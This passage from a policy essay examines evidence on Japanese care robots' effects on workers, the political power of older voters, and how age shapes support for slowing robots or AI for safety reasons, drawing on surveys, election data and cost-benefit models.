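Using later data, Lee and colleagues also found that employment and retention rose with robot adoption, most clearly for care workers on flexible contracts and for monitoring robots. These associations cannot confirm the 28% figure.

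### Weak points in the subsidy comparison

Prefectures based their subsidy plans on how many robots nursing homes told municipalities they intended to buy. Ambitious homes might both plan to buy more robots and hire more people, so prefectures with many such homes could have larger robot plans and more hiring even if robots had no effect on hiring. Eggleston and colleagues respond that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and that robots made up a small part of a much larger care budget. This makes local labour shortages a less likely explanation but does not rule out the homes' ambition.

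The result also depends on what the researchers adjust for. With no adjustments, the estimated effect on the number of care workers is negative, though too imprecise to mean much. It stays slightly negative when they adjust for the prefecture and basic features of the home, but rises to 28% once they adjust for the number of residents at each level of need. This last adjustment is reasonable, since a home with 90 very frail residents needs more staff than one with 50 healthier ones. Still, the finding deserves more caution because it appears only after that adjustment.

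The evidence for growth in flexible contracts is stronger, because the growth appears as soon as the researchers adjust for differences between prefectures. In one intermediate version of the analysis, however, the number of regular care workers falls significantly, so some homes may have used robots to replace secure jobs with less secure ones.

The evidence on retention is mixed. About a third of managers called retention a problem, so the estimated drop of 26 percentage points would almost eliminate the complaint, but the uncertainty ranges from about 2 points to 50. Turnover did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so managers may have worried less about losing staff without losing noticeably fewer.

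The study also covers a single year. The researchers tried to repeat it for 2018, but by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that the differences between them no longer predicted which homes had robots. According to Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage*, the comparison let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effects of robots, but the researchers write more cautiously in the paper that their strategy can "suggest causal effects" and call for further work. The evidence is good reason to doubt that early care robots destroyed many jobs, but the 28% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

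### Lower pay for nurses

In 2021, Eggleston and colleagues reported that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22%, or roughly ¥76,000 on the average salary in their data. They also found that the share of a nursing home's revenue spent on pay fell by 7.7 percentage points.

The abstract of the May 2026 version no longer mentions pay, and the wage estimates now appear in an appendix. In those estimates, nurses' monthly pay is still significantly lower in homes with robots, by about 24% when the coefficient is converted to a percentage.

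The researchers' explanation is that bed sensors reduce the need for night rounds, so nurses work fewer night shifts and lose the extra pay. More nurses may also have moved to part-time work. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether nurses earned less for the same work or worked fewer unpleasant night shifts. Nurses who value their sleep might welcome fewer night shifts, unless they rely on the night allowance to pay their rent.

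Care workers' pay hardly changed, with an estimated fall of about 3% that could easily be due to chance. Their pay had little room to fall, since those paid by the hour earned an average of ¥965 in 2017, when the average minimum wage was ¥902.

### Sore backs and fixed fees

Slowing care robots would protect care workers from a threat that barely exists so far. Care workers are scarce, and the robots now in use have not visibly reduced their number. These workers would lose help with the hardest part of the job. In a health ministry survey, 14.3% of people who had left care work gave back pain as a reason. In Eggleston and colleagues' survey of managers, 86% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce physical strain such as pain, and 88% said the same of free-standing ones, though their staff might be less enthusiastic.

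In most industries, workers who are hard to replace can demand higher pay. A restaurant that can't find cooks raises their pay and then its prices. But the government sets the fees of Japanese nursing homes, so slowing robots could leave care workers with the same heavy lifting and no extra pay until the government next raises those fees.

A shortage gives care workers some power, since a home that loses too many staff has to close beds. The government might then agree to higher fees sooner, and care workers would gain from slower robots. But that gain would depend on a political decision and come after a period of worse working conditions.

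A bed sensor saves a care worker a walk down the corridor, but a more capable robot, such as a humanoid that could wash, dress and feed a resident, would replace most of the worker's shift. Reviews cited by Eggleston and colleagues find that nursing staff welcome robots for heavy or indirect tasks but object to them for intimate ones such as bathing and feeding. If homes bought robots for intimate tasks despite these objections, slowing robots would begin to protect care jobs as well.

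The data do not show that a slowdown would help migrant care workers by leading homes to hire them instead of using robots. In 2017, homes with robots were more likely to employ migrants, and the subsidy comparison found no effect in either direction.

### How large a robot tax do workers justify?

Leaving AI safety aside, economists have asked whether governments should slow automation to protect workers. The traditional answer is no. In this view, firms should use the cheapest methods, and the government should then tax the winners and help the losers. Arguments for a robot tax start from the fact that governments redistribute imperfectly.

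Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, focus on people who have already chosen their occupation. A 50-year-old routine worker cannot easily become an engineer, while a 15-year-old can still train for work that robots don't do. A tax on robots supports routine wages and so helps the older worker in a way that income tax alone cannot. It also makes production less efficient, which limits how high it should be. In their example, based on the American economy, the best tax rate is only a few percent, and it falls to zero once the existing routine workers have retired. A routine worker who is 35 today might not retire for 30 years.

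In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) derive a formula for the best robot tax without relying on one detailed model of the economy. The formula uses evidence on how robots change pay at different points of the wage scale. If robots reduce low wages more than high ones, taxing robots narrows the gap and lets the government rely less on income tax, which discourages work. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's American evidence, they estimate a best tax of between 1% and 3.7%. They set no end date for the tax but show that the best rate can shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

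Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that even a government that does not care about inequality has a reason to slow robots. Displaced workers need time to find new work, and many cannot borrow to get through it. Suppose a machine costs a worker ¥1 million in pay this year and adds ¥1.1 million to the economy next year. A firm that can borrow at 3% will buy it. The worker, who has no savings and must pay rent, might give up ¥1.3 million of next year's income to have ¥1 million now. Even if he received the full ¥1.1 million next year, he would be worse off. Firms ignore this cost, so they automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi recommend slowing automation while displaced workers move to new jobs, but not taxing it in the long run.

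These policies are mild compared with what a safety advocate might want. On Forethought's assumptions about what a humanoid costs and earns, a 3.7% tax would add $3,700 to its price and delay the point at which it pays for itself by about six days, which would deter almost no buyers. Robots that did more damage to low wages could justify a higher rate, but a tax designed to protect workers would end once those workers had retired or found new jobs, whether or not advanced AI was safe by then.

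The same theories give little reason to tax the care robots now in use. Bed sensors and lifting aids do not seem to have put care workers out of work or significantly reduced their pay. If these devices help an overstretched and badly paid workforce, concern for workers could even support the subsidies that Japan already offers.

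## How much power do older voters have over policy?

A government that slowed robots would have to answer to its voters, many of whom are old in an aging society. Silver democracy is the claim that governments serve older voters first because they are so numerous and politically active. If this claim is right, a policy that took help away from older people would be very hard to pass.

The phrase combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that older people cast a large share of the votes, that people their age fill parliament, and that spending and laws favour them.

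### The voter in the middle

The reasoning usually starts with the median voter, the person whose preferred level of state spending on older people is in the middle. It assumes that voters disagree only about this amount, and that each likes a proposal less the further it is from their own preference. If two parties compete, the one that offers what the median voter wants cannot lose. If its rival offers less, the median voter and everyone who wants more spending will vote against the rival, and the same logic applies in reverse if the rival offers more. Oguro's *The Influential Elderly* applies this to Japan, arguing that as the population ages, the median voter gets older and policy follows that voter's preferences.

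Suppose a government proposes to take ¥10,000 a year from everyone under 65 and give ¥10,000 a year to everyone over 65, and that voters expect to live to 85. A 30-year-old would pay for 35 years and collect for 20, so she would vote against it. A 59-year-old would pay for six years and collect for 20, so he would vote for it. Voters over 45 would gain overall. In Japan's lower house election of October 2024, people over 45 cast nearly three-quarters of the votes, according to an interior ministry sample republished by Kanagawa Prefecture. The proposal would therefore win easily if everyone voted selfishly and considered nothing else.

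In the same sample, the median eligible voter was 54 and the median actual voter was about 59. A 59-year-old in Japan still pays the working-age care premium and often has a parent in their eighties. So even if the theory holds exactly, it predicts policies that suit people approaching retirement, whose needs differ from those of people who are bedridden.

Real elections also involve many issues, so a 70-year-old may choose a party for its defence policy or its leader. The assumption that people vote for their own benefit is even more doubtful.

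### Why Japanese politicians fear upsetting grandmothers

Japanese politicians sometimes argue for higher taxes to avoid leaving debt to the country's children, but they rarely argue for lower pensions on the same grounds. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Politics*, a talk at the Brookings Institution, Umeda (2014) calls the argument for lower pensions politically suicidal and gives five reasons.

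Older voters are numerous. The median eligible voter was 52 in Japan in 2013 and 45 in the United States in 2010. Older people also vote at higher rates, which raised the median age of those who voted in Japan's 2013 upper house election to 57. In a 2006 survey, over 60% of people above 50 wanted more spending on pensions, compared with roughly 45% of younger people.

Umeda's fourth reason is that older people care more about welfare. In a survey run since 1972, Japanese voters pick all the issues that matter to them when they choose a candidate. Older people have regularly picked welfare, while younger people have had other priorities. The difference remains after Umeda adjusts for older people's greater attention to political issues in general.

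The last reason is the electoral system. Most lower house seats go to the candidate with the most votes in a single-member district. If 60% of electors vote, a candidate can win with the support of 30% of all electors, so candidates benefit from concentrating on a small group that reliably votes. Rural districts, where people are older, also get more seats than their population justifies.

Those extra rural seats have little effect, since Umeda estimates that they raise the effective median age in upper house elections by only one year. The gap in preferences between older and younger people is also modest. Nearly half of younger people wanted higher pensions too, perhaps because a parent with a decent pension needs less help from them. The importance older people give to welfare may matter more than either. A 35-year-old who mildly dislikes higher pensions but votes based on the cost of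 childcare will not vote against a politician for raising pensions.

### Votes at each age

A group's share of the votes equals its share of electors, multiplied by its own turnout and divided by overall turnout. In the October 2024 sample, people aged 65 or over made up 34.8% of electors and 62.4% of them voted, against 55.0% of all electors. Their share of the votes was therefore

34.8% × 62.4 / 55.0 = 39.5%.

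People aged 60 or over made up 42.0% of electors and cast 48.2% of the votes, just short of half.

Young people then voted in much larger numbers in the upper house election of July 2025. The table's vote shares for 2025 are estimates because they combine turnout at each age, from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国政選挙における年齢別の投票率の状況*, with the age structure of the 2024 sample.

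| Age | Share of electors | Turnout, 2024 | Share of votes, 2024 | Turnout, 2025 | Share of votes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25.4% | 40.3% | 18.7% | 51.6% | 22.3% |
| 40–64 | 39.7% | 57.9% | 41.8% | 62.0% | 41.9% |
| 65–79 | 22.5% | 69.8% | 28.6% | 68.6% | 26.3% |
| 80 or over | 12.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% | 45.7% | 9.6% |

In 2025, people aged 65 or over cast about 36% of the votes, barely more than their share of electors, so their weight came almost entirely from their numbers rather than from higher turnout. They cast 1.6 times as many votes as people under 40, down from more than twice as many in 2024. Between the 2022 and 2025 upper house elections, turnout rose from 37% to 52% among people aged 25 to 29, but only from 66% to 69% among those aged 70 to 74.

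The lower house election of February 2026 offers less clear evidence. The ministry reported overall turnout of 56.3%, up from 53.9% in 2024. The Tokyo Metropolitan Election Administration Commission's *令和8年2月8日執行衆議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要* shows that turnout in the capital rose from 2024 in every age group under 75. It was lowest at ages 21 to 24 (40%) and highest at ages 65 to 69 (71%). In rural Yamagata, turnout among people in their early twenties stayed at 34%.

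Young people in Japan once voted at higher rates than older people. In the 1967 lower house election, 67% of people in their twenties voted, compared with 57% of people over 70, according to the ministry's long-run data. By 2024 the figures were 35% and 60%. The gap opened mainly because turnout fell among the young, and turnout in 2025 suggests that it can rise again.

The turnout gap between older and younger voters is also unusually wide in Japan. Yasuo Takao, a researcher at Curtin University, cites an OECD study in Asia Times that put the gap between people aged 55 or over and people under 35 at 25 percentage points, about twice the average for developed countries. In Germany, where people complain of a *Rentnerdemokratie*, or pensioners' democracy, the gap between older and younger voters was under 10 points in the 2021 election, according to the data graphics site Voronoi, so pensioners'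 influence there depends more on their share of the electorate.

### Six members of parliament in their twenties

Members of Japan's lower house are about as old, on average, as the people who elect them, but few are young. The winners in February 2026 had an average age of 54.7, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Lower House Election Winners Aged 54.7 on Average* (2026), almost the same as the median elector. The oldest was 85. Only six were in their twenties, about 1% of the 465 seats, while people aged 18 to 29 make up 13% of electors.

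Electoral rules partly explain this. Candidates must be at least 25 to stand for the lower house and 30 for the upper house, and those running in a single-member district must deposit ¥3 million, which is harder for younger people to afford. These rules would keep young people out even if voters of every age were happy to elect them.

The age of politicians seems to affect their policies. *Silver Democracy* (McClean, 2020), a doctoral thesis on Japanese local government, compared towns where a younger or older candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost, since such towns should otherwise be much alike. Younger mayors spent more on child welfare. Older mayors did not spend more on welfare for older people, although they favoured subsidies for them, especially in towns with many older residents. A shortage of young politicians therefore appears to harm children more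 than it benefits pensioners.

### Does the money follow the votes?

Government spending is the most common evidence that older voters get their way. *"Silver Democracy" Likely Winner in July Election* (Yakushiji, 2016) reports that in fiscal 2013 Japan spent ¥54.6 trillion on benefits for older people, including pensions and nursing care, and ¥6.1 trillion on support for families. Yakushiji adds that before the upper house election of July 2016, the government postponed a rise in the consumption tax for the second time, and in June it began paying ¥30,000 each to 11 million older people on low incomes. Meanwhile, it delayed grants for students, and more than 23,000 small children were waiting for a daycare place.

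The nine-to-one ratio is weak evidence of older voters' power. Any country with a public pension spends far more on the old than on the young, because pensions replace a whole income and child benefits do not. The tax delay is also weak evidence, since about 60% of all voters agreed with it. The cash payments look much more like an appeal to older voters, but they came to only about 0.6% of what the state was already spending on older people each year.

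Oguro and a colleague, Manabu Shimasawa, tested the claim with data from 2000 to 2010. Welfare spending on older people rose with the median age, even after they adjusted for income, the state of the economy and political factors. Oguro interprets this result cautiously, with good reason, because a country with more people over 75 pays more for pensions and care even if none of them vote. Rising spending per older person would be better evidence of political power.

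Figures by the political scientist Julia Lynch, which Umeda reproduces, also count against an automatic link between age and spending. Lynch compared spending on older people with spending on everyone else in 20 developed countries. The ratio fell in nine of them between 1960 and 2000, when nearly all developed countries were aging. If older electorates simply voted themselves more money, the ratio should have risen almost everywhere.

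Japanese politicians have not always avoided cuts, either. The 2006 limits on care services, the higher charges for better-off users and the rise in older people's care premiums all left older voters worse off. Most of these changes came gradually or fell on people with higher incomes or lighter needs, which may be why they were possible. Calling cuts politically "suicidal" is therefore too strong, though the word might still fit a sudden cut in everyone's pension.

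### Would older people put the young first?

In 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, Japan's Cabinet Office asked people aged 60 and over in several countries whether government policy should give priority to the young or the old. In Japan, 31% said the young should come first, the highest share of any country surveyed, Takao reports in Asia Times. The share was 14% in the United States and 17% in both Germany and Sweden. In other government surveys, older Japanese people accepted limits on social security as readily as other age groups did.

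Takao adds that no study has found clear evidence that older Japanese people vote out of self-interest, and suggests several reasons. Nearly half of Japanese men in their sixties still work, and they may identify with younger colleagues more than with pensioners elsewhere. Care insurance covers everyone who needs it, whatever their income, which leaves older people with less to campaign for. The large generation born just after the war grew up with student protests and campaigns against pollution, and Takao thinks this left many of them with a lasting concern for the common good.

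Fewer than a third of older Japanese people told interviewers that the young should come first, even though saying so required no sacrifice. Umeda's survey found a gap of about 15 points between older and younger people on pension spending. McClean found that voters and candidates in Japan prefer welfare policies that benefit their own age group. The evidence suggests that older people lean towards their own interests but don't vote on them alone. Okamoto's simulation of a vote on pension cuts assumes pure self-interest, so it probably exaggerates how badly the young would lose.

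Japan has a much wider age gap in turnout than Germany, but older Japanese are more willing than older Germans to put the young first, so a wider turnout gap does not necessarily mean that older voters are more selfish.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Pensioners do not appear to dominate recent Japanese politics. In October 2025, the Japan Innovation Party brought its promise of lower premiums into an alliance with the Liberal Democratic Party. Four months later, the Liberal Democrats won 316 of 465 seats, the most any party has won since the war, while the main opposition fell to 49, according to ANU Crawford School's *How Sana-mania swept Japan*.

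Younger people were happier with this result than older people. In a Yomiuri Shimbun poll, 63% of people aged 18 to 39 were pleased with it, compared with 58% of those aged 40 to 59 and 55% of all respondents, according to The Star's *Young voters and men more satisfied with Japan’s Lower House Election results* (2026). Both younger groups were above the average, so people aged 60 and over must have been below it. A party can evidently win a record majority in the world's oldest large country without being most popular among the old. But the poll measured satisfaction, much of which may have been enthusiasm for the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, so it does not show that anyone voted for lower premiums.

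Changes to social insurance in these years both protected benefits and added charges. In March 2025 the government froze a planned rise in the monthly cap on patients' treatment costs, after protests by patients' groups. The rise would have cut benefits, but the people who blocked it were seriously ill patients of various ages, who had public sympathy but few votes. Under a 2024 law, people of all ages, including those over 75, pay a levy for child support with their health insurance premiums from April 2026, which suggests that the government does not always put older voters first.

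Older voters in Japan can probably make cuts to their benefits slower, smaller or better targeted, because there are so many of them and they care about the issue. There is much less evidence that they can make a government put them first on everything, and their turnout advantage looks less secure than it did ten years ago.

### Frail people vote less

Most older people are healthy, and older voters' power comes from them. In Japan, only about one in six older people uses care insurance, which pays for the kind of help a care robot might one day provide.

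Turnout falls sharply at the ages when people become frail. In the October 2024 sample, it was about 70% among people aged 65 to 74, 69% among those aged 75 to 79, and 49% among those aged 80 or over. In the oldest group, 43% of women voted, compared with 60% of men. These women tend to be older than the men and are more often widowed, so fewer of them may have someone to take them to the polling station.

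Physical obstacles seem to affect turnout among the oldest voters a great deal. Heavy snow fell in parts of the country around the February 2026 election. In Yamagata, turnout among people aged 80 or over fell from 52.0% in 2024 to 45.9%, a drop about twice as large as among people in their seventies, according to Yamagata Prefecture's *第51回衆議院議員総選挙 年齢別投票率*. The figures come from one voting district in each municipality and cannot separate the effect of snow from other causes, but cold and ice are an obvious reason for someone who uses a walking frame to stay at home.

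Japanese law does little to help people in that position. In recent elections it has allowed postal voting only for people who have severe disabilities or need the highest level of care. Residents of larger care homes can often vote there if the home arranges it. People with dementia keep the right to vote, even under legal guardianship, but someone who cannot follow a campaign or remember the date is unlikely to use it.

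The turnout of frail people can be roughly estimated from the drop after 80. Suppose that 40% of people aged 80 or over are frail, and that the rest vote as often as people aged 75 to 79. For total turnout in the group to come to 48.8%, the turnout *x* of the frail must satisfy

0.6 × 69.0% + 0.4 × *x* = 48.8%,

which gives *x* = 18.5%. If half of the group is frail, *x* is about 29%. The method is crude, because healthy people of 90 may also vote less than healthy people of 77, in which case frail people vote more than this.

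Japan's 5.73 million users of care insurance equal about 5.5% of its 104 million electors. If 18.5% of them vote, they cast just under 2% of all votes. If they vote as often as the average person over 80, they cast about 5%. In both cases, the people with the most to gain from care robots cast fewer votes than people under 30, who cast 8.5% of the total in 2024. Critics of silver democracy usually complain that this younger group has too little political power.

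## Would older people oppose slowing robots?

Frail people cast few votes, so opposition to slowing robots among older voters would have to come mostly from healthy ones. What older voters want matters more politically than what they would gain, and the two can differ. A woman of 88 might be safer with a robot that could lift her but hate the idea of it touching her. A fit man of 62 might like the idea of a robot nurse he will never need.

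### A choice between two nursing homes

Some of the best evidence on what older Japanese people want comes from an internet survey of 4,314 people aged 55 to 75. Bertrand Achou and colleagues asked each person to choose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. In one, people provided all the care. In the other, robots and information technology provided much of the care in one area, chosen at random from communication, monitoring and help with moving about. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduces the results in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (2026).

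Sixty-five percent chose the home with robots, and on average people said they would pay 8% more than the usual fee for it. They most wanted robots that help people move about and least wanted robots that communicate. So far, though, robots have a better record in monitoring than in mobility.

The survey probably overstates enthusiasm somewhat, because people who answer online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology. It also included nobody over 75, and most people who need care start to need it after that age. But healthy people in their sixties and early seventies vote at the highest rates, so governments care a lot about their views.

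Other surveys also find more openness among people who are not yet old. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a survey that asked Japanese people, "Would you like to use a home-care robot when receiving care yourself?" Among 1,122 actual or potential users, those under 65 were the most open to it. In a comparison of three countries, 77.1% of respondents in Japan were willing to use care robots, against 70.3% in Ireland and 52.8% in Finland, according to Aged Care Guide, an Australian website. Those respondents included relatives and care workers as well as older people. The questionnaire, described in *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, defined a home-care robot broadly enough to include a monitoring system, so some of those who said yes may have been picturing a sensor.

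*People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports that when pollsters ask more bluntly whether people want a robot to care for them, most say no. A study by the technology company Hexagon found that people want robots in warehouses and factories but not in hospitals or schools, according to *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals* (Prolific North, 2026). A government that followed these preferences would restrict care robots but not factory robots, which are the greater safety concern because Forethought's worry about robots that build more robots begins in factories.

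Answers probably also depend on what people think the alternative is. Achou and colleagues asked about a home where people still did most of the work. Pew Research Center (2017) asked Americans to imagine a robot caregiver that would let an older person stay at home instead of moving into assisted living. Neither asked people to choose between a robot and a long wait for help.

Men were also much more likely than women to support having a robot care for them at home in old age, according to the University of Oxford's *Men more willing than women to accept robot care in old age*, which used data from 28 European countries. Women outnumber men at the ages when people most often need care, so an average across all adults may overstate support for care robots among the people who would use them.

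### What older South Koreans and care workers want

Older people and the workers who care for them want different things from robots. In August and September 2026, Kyung Hee University's AgeTech Research Institute surveyed 115 nursing home workers and 104 South Koreans aged 65 or over who lived in the community (The Korea Daily, *Care Robots*, 2026).

| | Older people | Nursing home workers |
|---|---|---|
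| Area of greatest demand | Emergencies and safety | Moving and transferring people |
| Most wanted function | Safety checks while using the toilet or bathing (32.7%) | Walking with residents to prevent falls (39.1%) |

Almost as many older people (30.8%) wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, and the same share wanted help with risks from cognitive decline, such as leaving the gas on or wandering off. The gap between 32.7% and 30.8% is two people in a sample of 104, so the order means little. The contrast with the workers, who rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden (72.3 points out of 100), is more informative, though it partly reflects where the two groups spend their days.

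Sensors could do many of the safety checks that older people asked for, but helping someone walk to the bathroom or lifting them into a wheelchair may require a more capable machine. A law that slowed only general-purpose robots might therefore disappoint care workers more than the people they look after.

The older people also had worries, most often that a robot would be hard to use (41.3%), touch their body (31.7%) or leave them with fewer human visitors (29.8%). At the forum where the institute presented these results, a researcher from Waseda University in Japan described humanoids that can turn and dress people, which involves the kind of contact that nearly a third of the respondents worried about.

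In *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, a South Korean study of 40 household tasks, older people were more willing than younger people to use a robot to clean kitchens, bedrooms and floors, while younger people were more willing to let one buy groceries. A robot that could do all of these tasks would be general-purpose, so slowing such robots could deprive older people of help they want, even if they would never let a robot bathe them.

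### Support for slowing AI

There is no known poll, in any country, on slowing robots for the sake of AI safety. The nearest evidence is American and concerns AI in general. In September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Stronger measures are popular too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose to slow down. A year earlier, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis*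 (2025) put support for an immediate pause at just under two-thirds. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but its figure is close to Verasight's.

Age makes little difference. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* gives the share of Americans who answered "too little" to what appears to be a question about how much AI is regulated:

| Age | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
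|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 74% |
| 30–49 | 57% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 65% | 67% |
| 65 or over | 73% | 70% |

The oldest group came first in one round and second in the other. With 200 to 300 people in each of these two age groups, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the September poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people aged 60 or over. The difference may have more to do with work than with survival, since YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that young adults are more likely than older ones to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on.

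Support for slowing AI might fall if a poll asked about robots and mentioned what people would give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but a slower technology industry is an abstract sacrifice for most people. Some would probably change their answer if the delay meant five more years without a robot that could help a parent up from the floor.

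### The stakes at 30 and at 85

There is an argument that older people ought to oppose restraint on purely selfish grounds, because they have fewer years to lose in a catastrophe and more to lose from waiting. Suppose a five-year delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone now. Let *L* be the number of years a person has left, *c* the healthy years she loses for each year of delay, and *r* the fall in the chance of catastrophe. She gains from the delay if

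*r* × *L* > 5 × *c*.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the argument:

| Person | Years left (*L*) | Healthy years lost per year of delay (*c*) | Total loss | Fall in risk needed (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 55 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Healthy 70-year-old | 18 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 percentage points |
| Frail 85-year-old | 6 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.2 percentage points |

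If restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the first two people would gain and the 85-year-old would lose. To break even, she needs a fall in risk about 90 times as large as the 30-year-old does, because she has about a ninth as many years to protect and each year of delay harms her ten times as much.

The result for the 85-year-old depends heavily on timing. If the catastrophe would come in ten years instead of now, she could not expect to be alive for it, so no reduction in risk would make up for the delay. The 30-year-old would still have 45 years to lose. But if useful robots are more than six years away, the 85-year-old loses nothing from the delay, and even a tiny reduction in a present danger would be worth having.

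The estimate of 0.05 healthy years lost per year of delay, or about 18 days, may also be too high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. A care robot offers much less than excellent health, so most of these patients would presumably give up much less than a month for one. If the true loss is a week per year of delay (0.02 years), the 85-year-old needs a drop of only 1.6 points.

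### Jones on the price of safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

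Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praises its simplicity but warns that its inputs are hugely uncertain.

Using one value for every life ignores the fact that older people have fewer years left. If 40 more years are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $137,500 to someone with 55 years left and $15,000 to someone with six. Even $15,000 would buy many hours of help from a human carer.

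Jones's result matters for democratic politics because it relies only on the interests of living people, many of whom can vote. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They object to relying on the interests of all future generations because that reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democratic governments could not adopt such a policy.

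### Bostrom on waiting for superintelligence

Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and has little to do with robots. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, people can still expect to live longer as long as

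(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's simpler cases the best delay is at most a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

How long it makes sense to wait depends strongly on age. Bostrom's model assumes that each person faces a constant yearly chance of death. On that assumption, someone with an average of six years left has a 57% chance of dying during a five-year wait, compared with 9% for someone with 55 years left. If an immediate launch had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the younger person would gain from waiting if the risk fell below about 12%, but the older person would lose even if it fell to zero. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch.

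Other writers disagree with his framing. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so having fewer years left does not make him want to hurry. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objects that people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as a good life for their children or a world they can understand.

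An earlier paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against a yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom summarises it as concluding that society should tolerate much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which summarises and extends that paper, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if society can pause to work on safety, or if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

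Bostrom's argument gives older people much less reason to oppose slower robots than slower AI. A care robot might make an 85-year-old's remaining years easier, but it would not give her centuries of life. Slowing robots would also let medical AI keep advancing, although it might slow laboratories and drug factories that would otherwise use robots. An older person who accepted everything in Bostrom's paper could still support slowing robots if she thought it would make superintelligence safer without delaying it much.

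### Would they vote that way?

If people followed self-interest alone, older Americans would oppose slowing AI much more than younger ones, but polls show no such gap. Bostrom anticipates this, noting that people may disagree about the risks, misunderstand their own interests or care about others.

Caring about a grandchild changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose the frail 85-year-old values her 30-year-old grandson's life as much as her own. Together they have 61 years at stake and would lose 0.275 healthy years from the delay, so the fall in risk she needs is

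0.275 / 61 = 0.45 percentage points,

down from 4.2. If she gives his years only a tenth of the weight of her own, she needs 2.2 points. Her grandson may care about her just as much, which raises the fall he needs from 0.05 points to the same 0.45. Bostrom thinks concern for younger and older relatives might roughly cancel out, but in this example it moves the grandmother much further than the grandson, because most of the years at stake are his.

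Older people without children may have less reason to accept a delay, and may want robots more because fewer of them have help at home. But they can still care about nieces, neighbours or the wider world, and the evidence from Japan suggests that older voters are not simply selfish.

Healthy retirees could be a bigger obstacle to slowing robots than frail people. Many have watched a parent's last years and fear the same for themselves, and they have many votes. Their fear might make them value a future robot more than the 70-year-old in the table does, especially if they dread becoming a burden on a daughter. The 8% that people in Achou's survey said they would pay for a nursing home with robots suggests that this demand is real, though they didn't actually have to pay it.

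Even so, few older people may vote on the issue. People tend to resent losing what they have more than missing out on what they never had, which psychologists call loss aversion. The Japanese patients who blocked a higher cap on treatment costs could say exactly what they would lose. But someone who falls in 2035 is unlikely to blame a law that delayed a robot that might have helped her, because nobody in her town will have seen one.

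This would change if robots became common in one country while another restricted them. Families there could then see on television what their parents were missing, and robot makers would have good reason to show them. Taking away robots already in use would be even harder, because families like that of Brenda Marquis in New Hampshire, whose husband has one, would feel the loss immediately.

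## Do concentrated costs and diffuse benefits doom restraint?

If few older people base their votes on robots they have never had, organised groups will have more influence over whether governments slow robots. A robot maker would know roughly what a limit had cost it, but people would never learn that the limit had saved them from a catastrophe. Political scientists have long expected groups like the robot makers to win such contests, but that expectation leaves out labour unions, which are well organised and have their own reasons to slow robots.

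### Why one firm can beat a million families

The usual argument comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson. People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because those who stay at home benefit just as much if the others succeed. A person has a selfish reason to join in only if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *v* is what she gains from success, *p* is how much her own effort raises the chance of success, and *c* is what the effort costs her.

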